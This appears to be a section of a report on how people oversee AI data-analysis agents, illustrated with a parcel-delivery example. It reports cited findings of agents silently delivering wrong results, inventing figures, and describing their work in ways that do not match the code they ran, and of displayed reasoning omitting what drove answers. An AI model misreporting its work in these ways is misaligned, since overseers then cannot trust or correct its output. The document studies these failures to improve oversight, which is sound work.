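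The WaitGPT study doesn't establish whether more experienced data analysts catch more errors. Its participants varied in experience, but the researchers didn't account for this when assigning them to groups and don't report detection rates by skill. Neither study covers familiarity with the data, which may help an analyst as much as programming skill.

### Fewer errors or better checking?

An interface can reduce the errors in a final report in two different ways. It can lead the agent to make fewer mistakes, or it can help the analyst catch more of them. If the agent makes a serious error in a share *e* of its analyses, and the analyst catches and corrects a share *c* of those, then the share of reports that still contain the error is

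$$e\,(1-c)$$

Suppose that without a plan, the delivery agent gets 30 of 100 analyses wrong and the analyst catches 40% of those errors, leaving 18 wrong reports. If reviewing a plan first reduces the agent's errors to 20, and the analyst still catches 40%, only 12 wrong reports are left. The company is better off, but the analyst has not become better at spotting errors, though someone who compared only the final reports might think so.

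In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents that operate websites and programs on a person's behalf. The participants worked on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how people delegated the work and how closely they were involved in it. The agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but once such an action was visible, the gains in people's ability to intervene successfully were weaker. Across all four, the strategy had a more reliable effect on how many problems people faced than on how well they corrected them.

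The study's tasks were not visual analytics, so its rates shouldn't be applied to it. Mistakes on a website may also be easier to see than mistakes in an analysis. The results concern correction after a problem becomes visible, and many problems in data analysis never become visible.

A study of an analysis agent should still count the two effects separately, recording how many errors the agent made under each interface and how many the analyst caught. In the interviews from Chen, Zhang and colleagues' study, whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement, even when they had the controls to intervene. The parcel analyst has the same difficulty with "join orders with scans", which looks like a routine step.

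No strategy was best on every subjective measure either, and the clearest differences, in trust, depended on the situation. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, also about computer-use agents, the interface that raised people's confidence without improving their judgement did help them find errors faster. That speed is useful when there are 20 reports to check, but such an interface may not help a team catch more errors.

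Asking people which errors they would notice can't replace testing whether they notice them. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collected users' accounts of failures by agents, such as not following instructions, exceeding their authority and misrepresenting what they had done, and asked people how noticeable each kind would be. Those who had experienced a failure rated it as more noticeable than those who only thought it plausible. Experience may have taught them what to look for, but people can report only the failures they noticed. An analyst who had unknowingly approved a tripled parcel count for a year, for example, would truthfully say that it had never happened. Because such failures go unreported, people's ratings will tend to make failures in general seem easier to notice than they are.

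## Where and why does oversight break down?

The errors that analysts miss have several causes, and a remedy for one may not work for another. For example, testing a finding on fresh data can expose a pattern that arose by chance, but not one that arose because the agent discarded the wrong rows. Researchers have observed some of these causes in people working with charts. They have found others in studies of automated statistics, design or flight simulation, so the importance of those causes in visual analytics is partly inferred.

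### Rows that vanish before the chart

Suppose the delivery agent receives records of 1,000 orders, 120 of them late. Sixty of the late orders have no arrival date because the parcels never got a final scan, and the company knows they were late only from its refund records. The agent needs an arrival date to calculate each delay, so it removes every incomplete row before drawing the chart.

| | Orders | Late | Late rate |
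|---|---|---|---|
| All orders | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |
| Orders with an arrival date | 940 | 60 | 6.4% |

The chart understates late deliveries because every order removed for missing scans was late. Removing incomplete rows is a standard step that does little harm when the removed orders resemble the rest. The chart still looks sound, since its labels are correct and its code ran without errors. If the previous season's scans were complete, the chart would show late deliveries nearly halving even though nothing had improved.

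Comparing row counts reveals part of the problem. The table shrinks from 1,000 rows to 940, but a 6% loss may not worry anyone. The analyst also has to check which orders are missing. Counting empty arrival dates separately for late and punctual orders shows that 60 of the 120 late orders have no date, compared with none of the 880 punctual ones. Without the refund records, the analyst could still calculate the range of possible late rates, from 6% if all 60 orders arrived on time to 12% if none did. Showing that range on the chart would make clear that the missing dates could double the late rate.

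The survey *Large Language Model-based Data Science Agent* (2025) describes agents that fill gaps in data or remove incomplete rows according to domain knowledge and predefined rules. Agents' reports may omit these choices. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) compared the code and written reports of 204 agent analyses and 19 human analyses of whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Between 7% and 9% of the decisions were in the code but not in the report. Among the 17 choices the study examined most closely, how an agent handled missing skin-tone ratings helped predict whether it concluded that the referees were biased (*p* = 0.037). With that many choices, one result at that level could easily be chance.

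Failures that look normal are common in automated analysis. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 580 runs that scored zero across three benchmarks, all by an agent that repeatedly verifies its own work. In 405 of them (70%), the agent delivered an ordinary-looking result and reported no problem. No analyst read the output of these runs, but the WaitGPT study found that people often failed to notice when the model had left out steps.

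Yan and colleagues built a system called RADAR that records the inputs and row counts of each operation, along with the values and missing values in the columns the agent inspects. It blocks an operation only if the record establishes that the operation conflicts with the data. For example, an agent might filter for "United States" when the country column contains only "USA" and "Canada". If RADAR has a complete list of the countries in that column, it rejects the query and returns the list to the agent. If it has only a sample, it lets the query run.

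RADAR reduced silent errors from 405 to 289 on 1,054 tasks. Among the results the agents delivered, errors in transforming the data fell from 12.4% to 3.7%, but errors in choosing which data to use fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. The missing orders are closer to errors in choosing data. Software can prove that a country name is absent from a column more easily than it can prove that an order without an arrival date belongs in the analysis.

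General alarms have a similar gap. In a case from *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), a simple rule flagged a merge that had multiplied the number of rows by 260, without using a language model. Its limit was fivefold growth, so it would have missed the tripled parcels. A rule written for the company's own data would work better. That rule would require the table to contain 1,000 distinct orders after every step, unless the agent lists the ones it left out and gives the late rate with and without them.

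Relying on the agent to investigate unprompted would be unwise. *SilentProbe* (2026) tested agents that query online data services, some of which return an empty result when they don't recognise a search term. The agent tried another term in only 11 of the 94 sessions that ended with an empty result, and none of those attempts recovered any data. Most answers included some caution, but about 12% contained a made-up figure.

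### Ten discoveries from pure noise

An agent can compare late rates across carriers, depots, weekdays and weather conditions in minutes. Suppose it runs 200 independent tests at the 5% significance level, and no real differences exist. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, so the agent should expect about 200 × 0.05 = 10 false positives. The chance of getting none is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500.

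Ranking the findings by significance brings the false positives to the top. The analyst then sees ten striking differences and not the 190 tests with no significant result. When no real differences exist, the smallest of 200 *p*-values averages about 0.005, so the leading finding will usually look convincing by itself. If the agent also tests ten real differences and detects eight, its list will have 18 significant findings, and more than half of them will be false.

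People also mistake spurious patterns for real ones when they work without agents. In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (2018), Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues had participants explore artificial datasets in which the researchers knew which patterns were real. More than 60% of the insights participants reported were false. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories* (2021) describes the participants as 28 moderately experienced analysts.

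In *Odds and Insights*, Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) argue that the 60% figure is hard to judge because the participants had no reason to avoid false insights. They point to an earlier study by Battle and Heer, in which analysts answered specific questions and got at most 25% wrong. The two figures measure different things, but the comparison suggests that a focused question makes people more careful.

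In an experiment, Sarma and colleagues gave people 12, 16 or 20 charts at once. Each chart showed the profits of 20 of a region's 200 stores, and participants earned more for correctly picking out the profitable regions. Those who saw each store as a dot made worse decisions than they would have by applying a standard test to each region without correcting for the number of regions. Those who saw confidence intervals or probability curves did better than the uncorrected test, but worse than a test with a formal correction for multiple comparisons. Displaying uncertainty therefore helps, but people don't fully allow for the number of charts they see.

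This breakdown is well established in visual analytics, although none of these participants worked with an agent. Automatic searching should make it worse, because software runs far more tests than a person would. In *Towards Sustainable Insights*, Binnig, De Stefani and colleagues illustrate this with a spurious survey finding that people who go to saunas were more likely to know that Mike Stonebraker, a database researcher, is not a character in *The Simpsons*.

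*VizRec* (2018) describes the simplest and safest remedy: testing each finding on data not used in the search. If the parcel company sets aside half of its orders and retests the ten false findings on them at the 5% level, only 0.5 of a finding should pass on average. This leaves the agent with fewer orders to explore, so it may miss small effects. The company also can't keep reusing the reserved orders, because they become part of the search once the agent has seen the results and gone back for new candidates. The step is easy to skip, as with the AdaLens regression.

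The other remedy is to count every test. Zgraggen and colleagues found that accounting for all the comparisons a person had made, including those that led to no insight, gave results similar to those from a separate validation dataset. One standard correction is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported to a chosen level *q*. It sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which

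$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and keeps the first *k* findings. With 200 tests and *q* at 5%, a single finding would need a *p*-value of 0.00025 or less, and a typical best result from pure noise is nowhere near that.

The correction fails if the agent reports only its successes. Suppose the report omits 190 tests and the analyst applies the procedure to the ten findings it includes, so that *m* is 10. For *k* = 10, the threshold is then 5%, which all ten *p*-values meet by definition, so every false finding passes.

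Agents have an advantage here because software can log every test they run, while nobody can list every comparison a person has made by eye. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) proposes building the correction into the interface, so that it runs automatically as the user explores. This takes special methods. *VizRec* points out that standard corrections assume a list of tests fixed in advance, but an exploring agent chooses its next test after seeing the last result. Neither a correction nor reserved data would restore the 60 missing orders. The reserved half would have the same kind of gaps, so the wrong late rate would pass the test.

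### How a first idea narrows the search

The agent's first finding can influence what the analyst looks at afterwards. If the agent blames a carrier, the analyst may spend the afternoon comparing carriers and never ask about the depot whose scanners failed. Psychologists call the effect of a first figure or idea on later judgements "anchoring", and design researchers use "fixation" for people's tendency to keep reworking an example they have seen.

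The clearest experiment comes from design. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues (2024) asked 60 people to sketch ideas for a chatbot's avatar. Those who used an AI image generator stuck more closely to the example they had seen at the start, and they produced fewer ideas, with less variety and originality, than those without one.

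Sketching is very different from data analysis, and an agent could also widen an analyst's search. In Li and Nakahara's simulation of chart design, the simulated analyst looked at 2.6% of the available sensors alone and 18% with the agent, which proposed sensors beyond the few the analyst already knew. But the simulated analyst was programmed to favor familiar sensors. Real analysts might explore more widely alone, or follow the agent more closely.

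Agents can also narrow one another's search. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of stock-market data and six hypotheses to test. At first the agents disagreed about as much as human teams do, largely because they made different choices on a few points of method. After they read the five top-rated reports, most of the disagreement disappeared. An analyst who wants several agents to check a finding should let each one finish before it sees the others' work, because later agreement may only mean that they copied the same choice.

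An analyst's opinion can have a similar effect on the agent. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents a short statement of belief about a disputed question, such as whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and told every agent to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents given opposite beliefs tended to reach opposite conclusions from the same data. A smaller gap remained even after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real connection between immigration and people's attitudes.

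According to the logs, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly the same results in the first round. Their results diverged as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and the choice of a final model widened the gap further.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found a weaker effect of belief in almost 5,000 runs. Telling an agent that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible changed its conclusions only modestly, while telling it to look for supporting evidence changed them substantially. The results may differ because Miao and colleagues required 100 models from every agent, which gave each agent many more results to choose from. If so, the risk grows with the length of the search. The same probably holds in visual analytics, where a request such as "show how the new carrier is causing delays" combines a belief with an instruction to support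 it.

The easiest remedy for narrowed search is to ask the agent a neutral question. The analyst can also write down or sketch what they expect before seeing the agent's answer, which makes a surprise easier to recognise. *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (2023) supports this practice, though only for discoveries people make themselves, not for narrowed search. Showing what the agent has not explored should also help. *AdaLens* has a panel that summarises how thoroughly a run has covered each column and type of insight, so an analyst could see that the agent had produced 20 findings about carriers and none about depots.

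Miao and colleagues propose measuring how selective a report is with an *m*-value, the probability that a plausible analysis of the same data would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having agents run and log many analyses. If six out of 200 reasonable analyses found a carrier effect at least as large as the reported one, the *m*-value would be 0.03, and the analyst should ask why the agent chose such an unusual result. By this measure, 13.5% of the human analyses in an earlier study of immigration fell in the most extreme 5%.

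The measure depends on which analyses the agents consider plausible. If nearly all of those analyses drop orders without an arrival date, a late rate of 6.4% will look typical and the correct rate of 12% will look extreme.

### Approval as a habit

People struggle to keep checking an agent carefully when it is usually right. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, is a classic demonstration. Volunteers worked on a flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in when it missed a fault. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it varied. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they did well in both conditions.

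An analyst who approves an agent's steps is usually in the worst of these situations, with other work to do and an agent that has been right for weeks. This comparison is an inference, since checking a gauge is simpler than checking an analysis, but recent studies of agents are consistent with it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers seemed to stay alert only briefly after a visible failure, and most HiLSVA participants chose full autonomy after three successful tasks. Both groups may have had sensible reasons to check less, because checking takes time and a person who has never found an error has little reason to expect one.

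Asking for more approvals can weaken oversight. If an analysis has 30 steps and a proper check of each takes five minutes, an analyst with half an hour can either check six steps properly or give every step one minute, which is too short to check any of them well. The six should be steps that can change the conclusion without changing how the chart looks, such as the joins, the row filters and the definition of a term like "late". The agent can choose colours and layout without asking, because the analyst will see the result anyway.

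It also helps to ask analysts for more than a click. Before showing the joined table, the interface could ask how many orders they expect, so that a large difference stands out. A company could also occasionally add a report with a known error to the queue, much as airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-ray scans. Analysts would then continue to see some errors, and the company could tell whether they were still checking the reports. Both ideas follow from the research on monitoring, and they need testing with analysts.

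If an agent stores approvals as feedback, a careless approval may damage more than the report being approved. The agent may treat it as confirmation of its method, and the error will then persist, just as a mistaken correction would.

### Explanations that don't match the work

Reading an agent's explanation is quicker than reading its code, but the two may not match. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes how an agent may claim in its rationale that it excluded trial accounts when the query it ran includes them. *DSAEval* (2026), a benchmark for data science agents, found cases where the code an agent had run did not support its final report.

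Human teams' reports contain such mismatches too. In the red-card analyses, Balaji and colleagues found that when a report mentioned a decision, its description matched the code about 92% of the time for agents and 85% for human teams. At 92%, a report that mentions 20 decisions would describe one or two of them wrongly on average. An analyst can find these errors by comparing the text with the code or the row counts. If the agent reports that it kept every order but the table has only 940 rows, the explanation is wrong.

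It is hard to find out why an agent made a choice, because the reasoning that many models display before they answer can seem sensible and still leave out what decided the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by adding hints to test questions. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may do better, and hints in test questions are an artificial case.

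In an example from Miao and colleagues that is closer to data analysis, two agents got almost the same result, a negative link between immigration and support for welfare. The agent with an anti-immigration belief took it as evidence. The agent with the opposite belief wrote that differences between countries had probably distorted the estimate, and decided to control for them. A statistician might give either reason, and neither passage mentions the belief in the agent's instructions.

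Analysts can test a suspected influence by changing it. If they suspect that the wording of a request decided the result, they can rerun the analysis with neutral wording. They should run each version several times, because an agent's results can vary even when the request stays the same. If the conclusion consistently changes with the wording, the wording affected it, even if the agent's explanation gives another reason.

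This evidence comes from test questions and automated statistics, so applying it to visual analytics is an inference, but a fairly safe one because the agents there are built on the same kinds of models. VIDEE's users trusted its results more because they could see the procedure. Displayed reasoning still helps analysts find problems when it mentions a shortcut, but the agent may also have taken shortcuts that the reasoning omits.

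### Can another AI do the checking?

People can't inspect everything that agents produce. Miao and colleagues' agents took about 15 minutes to complete each analysis, at a cost of $1.68. At that speed, one agent could complete 32 analyses in an eight-hour day, while a person who needed half an hour per review could check only 16. AI reviewers can check them all and read material that few people would have the patience for. Bertran and colleagues had an AI auditor examine the full transcript of every run, including the code and intermediate results. It rejected about a third of the runs, for reasons that included invented results and a failure to measure what the task required.

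In visual analytics, the reviewer often has to judge a picture. Ai and colleagues found that the AI judges in their benchmark of visualization agents agreed most with experts on explicit, visible criteria, such as whether a structure had the right colour. The judges were more likely to disagree with experts when they had to reason about the picture in several steps or assess its overall quality. Ai and colleagues also cite studies in which language models struggled with visual tasks that people find trivial. An AI reviewer is therefore better at confirming that a chart shows late orders in red than at deciding whether the chart supports the accompanying text.

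Several AI reviewers may also make the same mistake. In that benchmark, ratings from three different models agreed with one another more closely than the experts' ratings did (0.82 against 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement). The models may have applied the criteria more consistently, or they may have overlooked the same problems.

The risk is greater if the reviewer and the agent use the same model. Bertran and colleagues' auditor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four models doing the analyses. It rejected 18% of that model's runs and between 26% and 48% of the runs by each of the other three. These rates don't show whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better work or the auditor overlooked mistakes of a kind it would make itself. Ai and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing a judge model that none of the tested agents used.

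Using a different model as the reviewer doesn't help if it lacks the necessary information. Miao and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to review analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it passed 86% of them. Human experts reviewed 40 of the analyses, and a majority of the experts passed 31 (78%). The AI reviewer agreed with that majority on 28 of the 40. Both the experts and the AI saw only a summary of the final analysis, so neither could tell that the agent had picked it from 100 attempts. Similarly, a reviewer that sees only the delivery chart wouldn't know about the 60 missing orders.

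The reviewing agents that Luo and colleagues describe look mainly at the code and the finished chart. They would be more useful if they also received the original table, the row count after each step and a list of every test. Exact checks, such as the order count, can stay in ordinary code as long as it measures the right thing. Ai and colleagues tried scoring scripts by their similarity to a correct one and dropped the measure because working and faulty scripts often got similar scores.

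Analysts may also check a report less carefully once an AI reviewer has approved it. Suppose again that the agent gets 30 of 100 reports wrong and the analyst catches 40% of the errors, which leaves 18 wrong reports. An AI reviewer that first catches 20% of the errors would leave 24 for the analyst. If the analyst still catches 40% of those, about 14 wrong reports remain. But if the reviewer's approval makes the analyst less careful and they catch only 25%, 18 remain, the same number as without the reviewer. If they catch less than 25%, more wrong reports remain than without it.

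A reviewer that catches half of the errors leaves only 15 wrong reports even if the analyst stops checking altogether, although these may include the most damaging errors. The company can estimate how good its reviewer is by giving it old reports with known errors, including one with missing arrival dates. It can also estimate what the reviewer misses by asking an analyst to check a random sample of the reports the reviewer has passed, without telling the analyst that they have been passed.
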